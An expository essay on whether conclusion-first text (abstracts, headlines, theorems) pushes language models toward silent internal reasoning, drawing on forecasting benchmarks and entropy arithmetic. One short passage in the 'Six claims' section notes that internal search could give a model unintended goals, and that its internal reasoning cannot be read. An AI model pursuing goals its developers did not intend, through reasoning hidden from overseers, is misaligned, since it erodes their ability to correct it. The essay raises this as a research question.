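# What language models must work out when a text states its conclusion before its reasons

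## The question and the argument behind it

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, one piece at a time, in reading order. Much of its training text gives a result before the reasons for it. Scientists put their findings in the abstract, mathematicians state a theorem above its proof, and journalists put the outcome of a story in the headline. During training, the network has to assign probabilities to such a conclusion before any of the reasoning has appeared, so any reasoning that would improve those probabilities has to happen inside the network, without being written out. It is much less obvious that text in this order trains models to reason internally.

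Here is one small problem in both orders. Bold type marks the words that carry the burden of reaching the answer.

> What day of the week comes 100 days after a Tuesday? **Thursday**. Fourteen weeks make 98 days, and the two days left over lead from Tuesday to Thursday.

> What day of the week comes 100 days after a Tuesday? **Fourteen** full weeks make **98** days, and the **two** days left over lead from Tuesday to **Thursday**. So the answer is Thursday.

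In the conclusion-first version, to give "Thursday" a high probability, a predictor must already have worked out from the question alone that 100 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, and counted two days on from Tuesday. It still has to predict the explanation afterwards, but by then the answer is in the text. The reasoning-first version spreads the same work over four words. Each takes one small step from the text before it, and the final "Thursday" is copied from earlier in the text.

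### Prediction, loss and the forward pass

Engineers call the pieces of text tokens; a token is a common word or a fragment of a rarer one. Given everything up to some point in a text, the network returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Next-token prediction is the training task of making that probability high for the token the writer actually put there. The penalty for each prediction, the loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability *p* that the network gave to the actual token. With logarithms to base 2 the loss comes out in bits:

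$$\text{loss} = -\log_2 p = \log_2 \frac{1}{p}$$

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) call this loss by its older name in information theory, surprisal, in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, a paper on what a predictor with limited computation can learn from data. The loss is one bit if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, two bits if it gave a quarter, and zero if it was certain of the right token. An algorithm called gradient descent then nudges the network's adjustable numbers (billions of them in a large model) in the direction that would have lowered the loss.

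In the Tuesday problem, a network that has learned only that a day of the week comes next gives each day a probability of 1/7, for a loss of 2.81 bits. Suppose people who write such questions never make the answer the starting day, and the network has learned this too. It then divides the probability equally among the other six days, and its loss falls to 2.58 bits. This is a shortcut, a cue that lowers the loss without the derivation. A network that does the arithmetic and gives Thursday a probability of 99% has a loss of about 0.01 bits. The arithmetic therefore lowers the loss by a little over two and a half bits compared with the shortcut, on one token in a passage of thirty-odd.

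The network computes each set of probabilities in one forward pass, a single run through a fixed stack of layers. A hard token like "Thursday" gets no more layers than an easy one like "the". Besides its own computation, the pass can use only what the network computed at earlier tokens of the same text, including those of the question.

Developers also nearly always train with teacher forcing, which means the network predicts each token from the writer's actual preceding text, never from its own guesses. Even if it gave "Monday" the highest probability, its input at the next step contains "Thursday". More importantly, it cannot generate intermediate reasoning before predicting the answer. On the conclusion-first page the next token is "Thursday", and any probability the network assigns to another opening, such as "Let's see", adds to the loss.

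After training, a user can let the model write out its steps before it answers, which is called chain of thought. Each written token brings another forward pass, and later passes can read what earlier ones produced, so the model can split a long calculation into pieces that each fit into one pass. In direct answering, the user makes the model answer at once, so it can't split the calculation this way. Any answer it still works out correctly comes from silent derivation, meaning unwritten steps inside the network. Conclusion-first text puts the network in the same position at every conclusion.

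### Why a predictor may need more ability than the writer

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) addressed a broader question than the order of text in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. (GPTs are OpenAI's family of language models.) He argued against the belief that a model trained on human writing can get no smarter than the humans who wrote it. He asked readers to imagine that the internet contains a list of triples, each giving the product of two primes, then the first prime, then the second.

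In the list 8633, 89, 97, the first number is the product of the other two. The writer picked 89 and 97 and multiplied them, but a predictor that has read only "8633" has to find 89, for example by trying each prime in turn until the twenty-fourth divides it. Even with primes of several hundred digits, a computer can do the multiplication in an instant, but nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to undo it (cryptographers call operations that are easy to do but hard to reverse one-way functions). The predictor would therefore need an ability that the writer never had. Yudkowsky said that GPT was obviously not going to manage this for large primes. He used the example to illustrate the principle that no law limits a predictor's intelligence to that of the process it predicts. The example depends on the product coming first, because if the primes came first, the predictor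 would only have to multiply them, as the writer did.

His remark about science papers rests on a different gap, between recording a result and predicting it. He pointed out that some of the text on the internet is the results section of a paper, or a news story about an event that perhaps no human could have foreseen. The writer may not have inferred anything difficult. An experimenter can simply read a number off an instrument, but predicting that number requires knowing something about how that part of the world behaves. A 2026 newsletter essay, *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, gives a cleaner example, which it credits to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors write up patients with a disease that none of them understands. For example, a bat farmer comes in with a cough and later runs a fever. The doctors can record this without a theory of the disease,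 but reliably predicting the word "fever" eventually requires one. The essay grants that weaker models get part of the way just because "cough" and "fever" tend to appear near each other, which is the shortcut again.

Yudkowsky's post describes another gap, which is the most relevant one for conclusion-first text. People take hours or days to write much of what they publish, but a network has only one pass through a fixed stack of layers to predict each token. A human can spend an hour composing a rap battle, and the loss still rewards the network for predicting it under that limit. An answer followed by its explanation is a milder case. The writer reached the answer in steps short enough to write down, but those steps appear after the answer, so the network can't use them to predict it. A network might more plausibly close this gap than learn to factor large numbers or foresee the result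 of an experiment.

Tom Shlomi made the point about order explicitly in a comment under the post. Another commenter had objected that a model trained on human chess games would learn to play like a human, and that the chess program Stockfish would beat it easily. Shlomi replied that this would follow if texts always ran from causes to effects, but that texts often describe outcomes before the events that led to them. He argued that if a good enough predictor were trained on game records that name the winner first, one could get superhuman play by starting the prompt with a statement that White wins. He added that a predictor trained on texts that list the outputs of logic circuits before their inputs would, in the limit, solve any problem whose solutions are quick to check.

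The chess half of this is weaker than it looks. By Bayes' rule, a perfect predictor that has read "White wins" gives each White move a probability in proportion to

$$P(\text{move}) \times P(\text{White wins} \mid \text{move})$$

where both factors describe human players. That tilts human play towards moves that won against humans, including wins that came from the opponent's blunders. It should beat the average player in the collection. Whether it would beat all of them is far from clear. The circuit half does hold in principle, and Shlomi added that no real training process or architecture was likely to get there.

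### The detective novel is a different case

People often illustrate the same idea with a detective story, which gives its clues before its conclusion, though it is easy to mistake for an example of conclusion-first order. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told it to Nvidia's Jensen Huang in March 2023, in a conversation transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). After a complicated plot full of clues, the detective gathers everyone on the last page and says that the name of the criminal is, and the task is to predict the next word. Sutskever used the example to explain why more accurate prediction should mean more understanding.

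Finzi and colleagues, who quote a 2019 version, add that the author may have chosen the murderer first and built the story around that choice, without ever making the reader's inference. The prime triples show the same asymmetry.

But in the novel, all the evidence comes before the culprit's name. Writers of detective fiction even have rules to this effect. *Modeling Fair Play in Detective Stories* (2025) describes them as a demand for both coherence and challenge: the solution has to fit what the reader has seen, and the reader still has to work for it. The reader of an abstract has no such guarantee, since they have not seen the data and perhaps could not work out the finding from the title however long they thought. The novel also gives a network some hundred thousand tokens from which to build up a picture of the suspects, while the Tuesday question gives it about a dozen. So Sutskever's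 example supports the claim that a good prediction can require an inference that appears nowhere on the page, but it has no bearing on conclusions that come before their own evidence.

### What the loss rewards and what the network learns

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky the day after the post appeared. He accepted the headline claim that predicting internet text can require more than human ability, but objected to what people conclude from it. He wrote that what a loss function rewards tells you very little, in principle, about what the system will do. For example, some people try to predict winning lottery numbers because they would profit if they could, but this tells us almost nothing about their abilities. The prime triples show that some predictions are very hard, but they don't show what any particular GPT will learn.

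The idea behind this, which Kulveit called cognitive economy, is that a network has limited computation and has to allocate it where it reduces prediction error most. Another commenter, Ward A, noted that the loss counts all tokens alike, so predicting the word "capital" in a sentence about Nairobi can reduce it as much as predicting the fact a human examiner would ask about. Working out "Thursday" would reduce the loss by two and a half bits, but if the arithmetic takes up a lot of the network, using that capacity to predict other tokens across the training text may reduce the loss more.

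Paul Christiano, also an alignment researcher, used a game to illustrate that the difficulty of doing a task perfectly is little guide to a learner who is far from perfect. The game is rock paper scissors, except that a player sees the opponent's move in advance, encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem, but winning a third of the time is unremarkable.

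He also raised a question that the loss function does not settle: does a model think best when it works out for itself what a human would write, or when it predicts the human's own reasoning? For example, a model could predict the outcome of a news story directly, or it could predict what a human would write while reasoning step by step about that outcome. To the extent that the second route gives better answers, the model's ability would come from copying useful steps that it learned from text that gives reasons before conclusions. Christiano thought each route was better in some respects, since the direct route can use a model's tacit knowledge of news stories, which people lack. Experimenters can compare the two by testing chain of thought against direct answering on the same problems.

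One sceptic objected more bluntly that there was no reason to think existing architectures, at any realistic size and with any realistic amount of text, could ever predict well enough for extreme examples such as factoring large numbers to matter. On this view, the burden of proof lies with whoever raises those examples.

In a later round of reviews of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one commenter replied to Kulveit that he had read too much into the argument. On this reading, it concerns only the direction in which the loss pushes a network that already has roughly human abilities, and whether that push stops at the human level. The argument makes no claim about how low a given system can get its loss, which depends, as Kulveit said, on the system's architecture and limits. This seems right, and it saves the argument by narrowing it. The loss still pushes a network to improve past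 the human level, but it doesn't follow that the push is strong or that gradient descent can achieve the improvement. Another reviewer thought the question had little practical importance by 2024, because developers no longer train their models on human text alone. That is fair for finished products, but models still train on most of that text at the stage where prediction is the whole task.

### Six claims

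It takes six claims to get from a slope to the conclusion that conclusion-first text trains models to reason internally.

1. Conclusion-first texts are common in what models train on. If they are rare, the pressure is real and hardly matters.
2. What comes before the conclusion partly fixes it. The Tuesday question fixes its answer completely. The title of a drug trial leaves most of the result open, and no thinking recovers a coin toss.
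3. Predicting the conclusion well takes a derivation, and no correlate does nearly as well. If most published trials of a kind report that the drug worked, a network that has learned only this has already collected much of the saving. A network can also memorise conclusions that turn up again and again.
4. Training finds the derivation. There may well be settings of the network's numbers that carry it out and that gradient descent never reaches.
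5. A forward pass has room for it. Counting on from Tuesday presumably fits; the content of a ten-page proof presumably does not.
6. What the network learns is general. It could learn remainders on division by seven and nothing else. The boldest version has it learning a form of internal search, in which the network raises candidate answers and tests them against the question before it commits to a token.

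Claims 2 to 5 must all hold for the same text. If a conclusion follows strictly from the question but takes forty sequential steps to reach, the model may not have room to carry them out before predicting the conclusion. If it takes only one step, the model may predict it just as well from a correlate. Anything conclusion-first text teaches about reasoning therefore comes from conclusions that take more than one step but few enough for the model to carry out.

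The sixth claim is the hardest to argue by reasoning alone, because a training task does not determine the mechanism that performs it. Scott Alexander's essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* illustrates this with the brain. According to predictive coding, one theory in neuroscience, the brain organises itself by constantly trying to predict the next piece of sense data, and in doing so forms a model of a world with tigers in it. By the same reasoning, saying that a language model "only predicts the next token" is not evidence for or against internal search.

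The answer matters for two reasons to alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. First, a network that searches internally needs some criterion for choosing among candidates, and this is one proposed way a system could end up with goals its developers didn't intend. Second, people can read a chain of thought, but not the reasoning a model does internally.

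## Kinds of text that give the result first

A network can predict a conclusion well without reasoning its way to it. Here is a line of the sort found in introductions to number theory, with the conclusion in bold:

> Let *n* be an odd number. On division by 8, the square of *n* leaves a remainder of **1**.

A predictor could work out a textbook's statement that the square of an odd number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8. An odd number has the form 2*k* + 1, and its square is 4*k*(*k* + 1) + 1. Either *k* or *k* + 1 is even, so 4*k*(*k* + 1) is a multiple of 8. But the predictor may also have been trained on another textbook that gives the same fact, or have learned that the remainder in such a statement is 1 more often than 5. If the textbook instead gives the remainder when Maria picked a whole number at random and divided it by 8, all eight remainders are equally likely, and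 the loss on the answer averages at least three bits however much the predictor computes.

A conclusion is *derivable* if the text before it and general knowledge are enough to determine it or narrow it down, but only through reasoning. It is *recallable* if it appeared in other text the network was trained on, *guessable* if patterns in the subject or genre make it more likely, and *unpredictable* if nothing helps predict it. The remainder of 1 is derivable, recallable and guessable, so a network that has memorised it gains almost nothing from doing the algebra.

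### What is on the page when the conclusion arrives

| Kind of text | On the page before the conclusion | Where a prediction can come from |
|---|---|---|
| News headline | The outlet and perhaps the date | Recall, if other outlets ran the story; otherwise a guess |
| Paper title that states a finding | The journal or field, at most | Recall from papers that cite it; otherwise a guess |
| Result sentence of an abstract | Title, background, methods | Partly derivable, partly guessable; exact figures mostly unpredictable |
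| Theorem | Definitions, earlier theorems, the hypotheses | Derivable in principle; recall for well-known theorems |
| Answer on a question site | The whole question | Often derivable; recall for common questions |
| Answer key | The questions, if they are in the same stretch of text | Derivable with the questions, close to unpredictable without them |
| Court holding | The parties, usually the facts and the legal question | Partly derivable from the law; guessable from the court's habits |
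| Executive summary | The title and the organisation | Guessable from the organisation's known views; figures mostly unpredictable |

News stories usually give the outcome in the headline and first sentence, then the details in decreasing order of importance. Journalists call this order the inverted pyramid. Earlier newspapers more often told events in the order they happened. Historians who have studied old newspapers date the spread of the inverted pyramid to the end of the nineteenth century and into the twentieth. This makes the American Civil War a poor explanation on its own, though a popular account credits the change to war reporters who put the outcome first because the telegraph lines could fail. The order also suited editors, who could shorten a story from the bottom, and readers who stopped early.

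A headline gives a predictor very little to work with. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a study of digital twins, which are AI models built to imitate particular people. The finding depends on the third word, "not", which comes after only "AI agents". To predict that word, a predictor can use its general knowledge of AI agents, but it has no facts about the study.

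Abstracts were first written for people who would not read the paper. In 1832 the Royal Society of London began publishing collected abstracts of its papers separately. Many twentieth-century papers ended with a summary, and when journals moved it to the top, the conclusion came first even though the wording hardly changed. In 1987 a group of physicians proposed fixed headings for the abstracts of clinical papers, so that the objective and design always come before the results. In these abstracts, the result follows a description of what the researchers did but precedes the data and analysis.

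Titles give the result even earlier. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) called their paper *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, so a language model has to predict "surpass" before the text describes the experiment.

Mathematics comes closest to the ideal case for the argument, because a theorem states its hypotheses first and its conclusion follows strictly from them. The hypotheses don't determine which theorem an author will choose to state, however, and some derivations are long. The line about odd squares needs three or four steps, but the published proof of Fermat's last theorem takes more than a hundred pages, and any network that completes the statement of that theorem correctly does so from memory.

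On question-and-answer sites, the whole question comes first, often followed by a one-word answer and then an explanation. This kind of text is the easiest to study because experimenters can swap the answer and the explanation while keeping everything else the same. An answer key at the back of a textbook can be useless for this if the questions are two hundred pages earlier or in another file. The model then has only a list of letters, and with four options per question, its loss is about two bits per letter, which reasoning can't reduce.

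Court decisions fall in between. The United States Supreme Court puts a summary before each full opinion. The summary gives the facts of the case, then the word "Held", then the ruling with its reasons. The facts and the law narrow down the ruling. But the Court also reverses lower courts more often than it upholds them, so a model that has learned only this pattern can improve its predictions somewhat without knowing any law. Similarly, a reader who knows which organisation wrote a report can often guess the recommendation in its executive summary.

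A conclusion can also appear in several documents. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) report that their system predicted the outcomes of 276 economics experiments with 78% accuracy. Nobody could work out that figure from the title, but *The AI interviewer*, a paper on another subject, repeats it in a review of earlier work. A network that trains on both papers can use what it learned from one to predict the figure in the other. A finding that reaches the newspapers may appear in hundreds of documents. Repetition can also occur within a single web page. The hidden header of Gupta's story contains the same one-sentence summary three times, in fields meant for search engines and social networks.

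The range of genres makes it plausible that conclusion-first texts are common in what models train on. But a count of headlines and abstracts would overstate the pressure to reason, because it would include conclusions that can't be derived and ones that the network can recall or guess with less computation. Each conclusion is also short. In a 250-word abstract, the finding may take up 30 words, and most of those words serve a grammatical function.

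### One abstract, word by word

Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) published *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* The title gives the subject but not the answer. The abstract opens with "We tested whether" and then repeats most of the title, so these words are very easy to predict. The next sentence describes the method, in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to forecast the findings of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. A predictor could guess the model names from the date, but nothing earlier on the page points to the experiment's subject, so the words describing it are harder to predict.

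The result comes next. "We found that" is easy to predict after a sentence about methods, and so is "GPT-4", since the abstract has named only two candidates. The first informative words are "but not", which show that one model succeeded where the other failed. A predictor that has learned how much stronger GPT-4 is than GPT-3.5 has reason to expect this split. If that knowledge raises the probability of a split from one third to two thirds, the predictor needs one bit less to encode "but not". After those words, "GPT-3.5" adds no information.

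The next word, "matched", gives the main finding. GPT-4 could also have beaten the comparison group or fallen short of it, and that group has not yet appeared in the abstract. A network that has learned roughly how well GPT-4 handles questions about people can predict this word better than chance. It has little basis for predicting the size of the group, which was 119 human experts. If it spreads its probability evenly over the 200 whole numbers from 20 to 219, its loss on that number is 7.6 bits.

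The sentence ends with correlations between the forecasts and the actual effect sizes, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. GPT-4 scored 0.89. "Matched the experts" suggests a fairly high number, so the 8 is partly predictable, but the 9 is close to a one-in-ten guess, or 3.3 bits. GPT-3.5 scored 0.07, and "but not" had already made a low number likely. At the start of the abstract, the experts' score of 0.87 would have carried 6.6 bits if every value from 0.00 to 0.99 were equally likely. After "matched" and 0.89, a predictor can consider only the twenty or so values around 0.89, which reduces this to a little over four bits. Reading the conclusion is enough to get this reduction, even if the predictor hadn't predicted the conclusion itself.

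The ranges here are illustrative, but under any sensible choice, most of the loss in the result sentence comes from its figures, which no reader could have inferred. The words that inference helps predict, "but not" and "matched", account for perhaps a bit or two in total.

### BrainBench

Luo and colleagues tested how well people and language models can identify a study's result from the rest of its abstract. Their benchmark, BrainBench, uses abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. For each of 200 abstracts, a neuroscientist wrote a second version with the same background and methods but a different result, for example by changing "decreases" to "increases" or swapping the roles of two brain regions. The task is to pick the original. The 171 human experts who passed the attention and expertise checks were right 63.4% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and 66.2%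 of the time on the items where they rated their own expertise highest. Fifteen language models averaged 81.4%.

The models did not answer in words. Luo and colleagues computed each model's perplexity on both versions, which is 2 raised to the average loss per token in bits, and counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice. The two versions are identical up to the first altered word, so that part has no bearing on the choice. Write *c* for this shared context, *r* for the real result and *s* for the text after it, with *r′* and *s′* for the altered version. Apart from small differences in length, the model chooses the real abstract when this sum is positive:

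$$\log_2 \frac{P(r \mid c)}{P(r' \mid c)} + \log_2 \frac{P(s \mid c, r)}{P(s' \mid c, r')}$$

Only the first term measures how well the model predicted the result from the preceding text. The second measures how naturally the closing sentences follow, which a true forecaster would never see. The second term should be small because the people who altered the abstracts tried to keep them coherent to the end, but the 81.4% score still reflects both terms.

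The models used the context. They did much worse when Luo and colleagues showed them only the altered sentence, without the rest of the abstract, and they also did worse when other sentences from the same subfield replaced the study's own. Awkward edits and a general impression of the subfield therefore don't fully explain the models' performance.

Leakage is harder to exclude. One check compared each passage's perplexity with how far an ordinary compression program could shrink it, since a passage that is hard to compress but easy for the model to predict has probably been memorised. The Gettysburg Address, which is all over the internet, showed signs of memorisation, while BrainBench did not. However, this check detects only memorised wording. The training data could have included the finding in different words, in a preprint or a conference summary, and recall would then look like prediction.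 Two other checks address this better. The models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, although the earlier ones were more likely to have had a preprint in the training data. Luo and colleagues also trained a small model from scratch on published neuroscience, without preprints or any of the test abstracts, and it too beat the human experts.

If the models were not recalling results, they could still have been relying on regularities of the field rather than on anything like a derivation. Luo and colleagues lean toward this view and suspect that prediction in neuroscience draws on many noisy signals from different subfields, in which case chain of thought would not help. Consistent with this, models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones, and the items that were hard for people were mostly different from those that were hard for the models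 (a correlation of 0.15, against 0.75 between one model and another).

*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on scientific text in reverse order also excelled at BrainBench. These models read the result before the methods, so they cannot be predicting the result from the methods. They can still pick the real abstract because, at least for an ideal predictor, the probability of a whole passage is the same whether it is calculated from the beginning or the end. BrainBench therefore measures how well a result and its methods fit together. Success on it is good evidence that what comes before a conclusion partly determines it, but weaker evidence that models infer the conclusion from what comes before.

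### Forecasts in social science

Lippert and colleagues' 0.89 suggests that GPT-4 could forecast a psychology experiment as well as a group of experts. Lehr, Caliskan and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT as Research Scientist*, tested the same two models on less familiar material and got a very different result. The models had to predict how countries differed in explicit attitudes, which people report themselves, and implicit attitudes, which researchers infer from reaction times. The data came from 2.3 million people in 34 countries and went online only after the models' training data ended.

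GPT-4's predictions of explicit attitudes to sexuality correlated at 0.71 with the real pattern, and GPT-3.5's at 0.60. For implicit attitudes to sexuality, the correlations were 0.15 and about zero. Neither model's predictions had even a small positive correlation for attitudes to age or for stereotypes about gender and science, and GPT-4's predictions of explicit age attitudes correlated negatively, at −0.40.

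GPT-4's answers about implicit sexuality attitudes correlated at 0.95 with its answers about explicit ones, as closely as repeated answers to the same question correlated with each other. In effect it gave one answer to two different questions, and that answer was good where people have written a lot. Several searches by Lehr and colleagues indicated that attitudes to sexuality are better represented in text than the other two subjects. A model that worked out its answer from the difference between self-report and reaction time would have given two different answers. So the success on explicit attitudes looks like general knowledge about countries, and there is little sign of inference about the study.

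A larger study, published in *Nature* in July 2026, had more favourable results. According to *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, a report in the German newspaper taz, the researchers took 70 American survey experiments with over 119,000 participants and had GPT-4 play fictional participants of various ages, backgrounds and political views. The simulated results correlated strongly with the real ones, even for studies that nobody had posted or published before GPT-4's training data ended, so leakage cannot explain all of the correlation. But GPT-4 did clearly worse on 15 very large studies and, like human forecasters, it overestimated effects, by a factor of about two.

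Accuracy also depends on the type of result. Cui and colleagues, whose work *The AI interviewer* summarises, used GPT-4 to re-run 154 psychology experiments and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. A main effect is a plain difference, such as people giving more when someone watches them. An interaction is a case where one factor changes the effect of another, such as being watched mattering only to people who know the watcher. Researchers usually test for a main effect because they expect to find it, so a model can often guess correctly that the effect exists, in the expected direction, without reasoning about the experiment. This guess helps much less with interactions. Chen and colleagues, who reported 78% overall, also found weaker performance in experiments on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Their experiments came from well-known economics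 literature, so accuracy alone cannot show whether the model predicted a result or remembered it.

Some regularities carry over between studies. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an open model on 2.9 million individual responses from 210 experiments. On studies that were new to it, its predictions were 26% closer to the real distribution of answers than the original model's, a gain that cannot come from memorized results. It probably comes from learning how people tend to answer, which is what "guessable" means here.

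Language models are much worse at predicting the size of an effect than its direction. In *Automated Social Science* (2024), a language model predicted how strongly one factor would influence another in simulated social situations where language models played the people. Its estimates were on average 13.2 times larger than the experimental results.

### Forecasts in AI research

AI research suits this kind of test because an experiment often ends in a single score. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers and asked language models which method had won on more of the benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs from before June 2024, then tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one method was newer. During the test, it had a search tool that found only older papers. It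 chose correctly 77% of the time, compared with just over 51% without the extra training.

Wen and colleagues describe that lower figure as no better than random guessing. This is a little harsh, since a model had to pick the right method in both orders of presentation to get a point, and random guessing would score 25%. Their comparison with people needs more caution because the sample is small. On 45 pairs about language processing, the system got 29 right (64.4%) and the majority vote of five experts got 22 right (48.9%).

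The study also tested whether the system relied on shortcuts. Researchers tend to publish methods that beat older ones, so a system could learn to pick the newer method, but this one was about equally accurate when the older method won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the descriptions of losing methods did not lead it to favor them either. Its accuracy was 63.6% on 35 research ideas that had never appeared online, so it could not have recalled those results.

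The 77% came from training on bare outcomes. The model read about the two methods and had to name the winner with no reasoning in between. When Wen and colleagues instead trained GPT-4.1 on its own chains of thought, keeping only those that reached the right outcome, accuracy was about 48%. They suspect that the reasoning was often unsound, because a model close to guessing will sometimes reach the right outcome by luck. Training on bare outcomes can thus improve a network's predictions of new outcomes. It is unclear whether the network learned to derive outcomes or picked up subtle regularities of the field. GPT-3.5 improved only from 45.0% to 53.7% on the same data, so any such regularities were not trivial.

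Experience with similar experiments seems to help a great deal in predicting results. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) drew on more than 2,600 records of past experiments and found that knowledge from them raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual results by 0.27 for new experiments in the same setting. This knowledge could help more than switching to another model or letting the model reason for longer. Forecasts also have to beat simple rules. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of research judgement, compares models' score predictions with two rules that don't require reading the description of the experiment: repeating the last score in a series and repeating the best score so far. Repeating the best score does slightly better, with an error of 0.561 against 0.608.

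Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, gave five current models far more information than any abstract does. Each model saw the complete code of a small machine-learning program, its score, a proposed change and the exact edit to the code, and then predicted the new score. Over 269 changes, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted the direction of the change in score 82% of the time, and the weakest, Kimi K3, did so 69% of the time. Opus 5.5's predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the outcomes (an R² of 0.49). The study had no human comparison group, and since each change ran only once, nobody knows how much of the remaining variation was noise.

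Two of the changes show that some results are easier to predict than others. One program predicted which requests for a free pizza would succeed, and the change added a column for the username of the person who gave the pizza, where known. A request with a known giver has presumably succeeded, so the column nearly reveals the answer. The score rose by 2.75 standard deviations of the outcomes on that task. Opus 5.5 had predicted a rise of 2.96, while Kimi K3 had predicted a fall. The other program identified dog breeds, and the change made the penalty on large values in its first classifier ten times stronger. GPT-6 Astra had proposed this as a change that would lower the score. Opus 5.5 predicted a fall of 1.29, but the score rose by 1.00. Probably only training the program could have shown which way the score would move.

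Bansal and colleagues also conclude that all five models underestimate the size of changes, because predicted changes grow more slowly than actual ones, with a slope of 0.61 for Opus 5.5. This conclusion is doubtful, because a forecaster with incomplete information should hedge towards the average. If its forecasts are perfectly calibrated, this slope equals its R². Opus 5.5's slope is higher than its R² of 0.49. Dividing 0.49 by 0.61 gives 0.80, which means that about 0.8 of a unit of change happened for every unit the model predicted. The same division gives between 0.62 and 0.72 for the other four models, so all five exaggerated the changes, as the social-science forecasters did.

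These models wrote out their reasoning before answering, at the highest setting available. When Bansal and colleagues lowered the setting, R² fell from 0.49 to 0.35 for Opus 5.5 and from 0.38 to 0.28 for GPT-6 Astra, but hardly changed for the two weakest models. Although the margins of error are wide, it seems that for the strongest models, part of the outcome was implicit in the code and inferring it took more computation than the low setting allowed.

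## Why order matters to a predictor with limited computation

The strongest models forecast experiments better when they could compute for longer before answering. A predictor with unlimited computation would gain nothing from such a setting. Its total loss would also be the same whether a text gave the answer or the reasons first. To see why, write *A* for an answer and *J* for its justification. The entropy *H*(*A*) is the lowest average loss that any predictor could reach on the answer, and *H*(*J* | *A*) is the lowest average loss on the justification once the predictor has read the answer. The chain rule of probability links the two orders:

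$$H(A) + H(J \mid A) = H(J) + H(A \mid J)$$

The left side is the total loss with the answer first, and the right side is the total loss with the justification first. They are equal because *P*(*A*) × *P*(*J* | *A*) and *P*(*J*) × *P*(*A* | *J*) are both the probability of the whole passage, and the logarithm in the loss turns these products into sums. The equality still holds when the passage follows a question, since we can condition every term on the question. In the Tuesday problem, the question determines the answer, so an unlimited predictor has no loss on "Thursday" in either order, and all its loss comes from the wording of the explanation.

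The equation covers only the total loss, which can be spread differently across the words in the two orders. A predictor may also need much more computation before some words than before others. If a real network can't finish that computation in time, its loss on the word goes up. It may not make up the difference on later words, and then the two orders have different totals.

### Two primes and their product

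There are 21 two-digit primes. Suppose each line of a list gives two of them, the smaller first, followed by their product, as in "43, 47, 2021". The same prime may appear twice in a line, so there are 231 possible pairs. If every pair is equally likely, the lowest possible loss on a line is log₂ 231, or 7.85 bits. When the primes come first, all of this loss falls on them, because a predictor that can multiply has no loss on the product.

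If the product comes first instead, a predictor that can factor has a loss of 7.85 bits on the product and none on the primes, because no two pairs have the same product. The total is the same as before.

A predictor that has a list of the 231 possible products but can't factor them also has a loss of 7.85 bits on "2021". If it then predicts the smaller prime by dividing its probability equally among all 21 primes, its loss on "43" is log₂ 21, or 4.39 bits. After that it can divide 2021 by 43, so "47" adds no loss. Its total is 12.24 bits, about 4.4 more than with the primes first.

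Shortcuts can reduce the extra loss. The smaller prime is 11 in 21 of the pairs and 97 in only one, and a predictor that has learned these frequencies has an average loss of about 4.1 bits on the smaller prime. The size of the product also helps. The smaller factor of 2021 must be between 21 and 44, because 45 × 45 is more than 2021 and a factor below 21 would require the other to have three digits. Only six primes are in that range, so a predictor can reach a loss of 2.6 bits without factoring.

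A network could memorise 231 lines. Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, ran a much larger version with primes below 100,000 and 100 million examples. They trained two networks of the same design, each with 405 million parameters. One read each line left to right, primes first, and the other right to left, product first. The table gives their losses, converted to bits.

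| | Smaller prime | Larger prime | Product | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited predictor, primes first | 13.0 | 12.5 | 0 | 25.5 |
| Network, primes first | 13.0 | 12.5 | 6.6 | 32.0 |
| Unlimited predictor, product first | 0 | 0 | 25.5 | 25.5 |
| Network, product first | 0.03 | 12.1 | 31.1 | 43.3 |

The primes-first network learned to multiply imperfectly, so its total loss was 6.6 bits above the lowest possible. The product-first network's total was almost 18 bits above that minimum. About 12 of those bits came from the larger prime, because reading the product reduced the loss on that prime by less than one bit. The other 5.6 or so came from the product, because it is also hard to recognise which ten-digit numbers are products of two such primes. Given the product and the larger prime, the network predicted the smaller one almost perfectly.

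Only about 46 million such pairs exist, so many of the 100 million examples must have been repeats. A network with enough capacity and training could have memorised the answers, so the gap between the two orders reflects this network's failure to memorise them as well as its failure to factor.

### A predictor with a time limit

Finzi and colleagues define two quantities for a predictor with limited computation. They consider every program that can give probabilities for a dataset *X* within a time limit *T*, and pick the one with the smallest sum of its own length in bits and its average loss on the data:

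$$P^* = \arg\min_{P}\left\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}$$

The average loss of this best program is the data's *time-bounded entropy*, which measures how much of the data still looks random within the time limit. The program's length is the data's *epiplexity*, which measures how much structure a predictor has to learn to get the loss that low.

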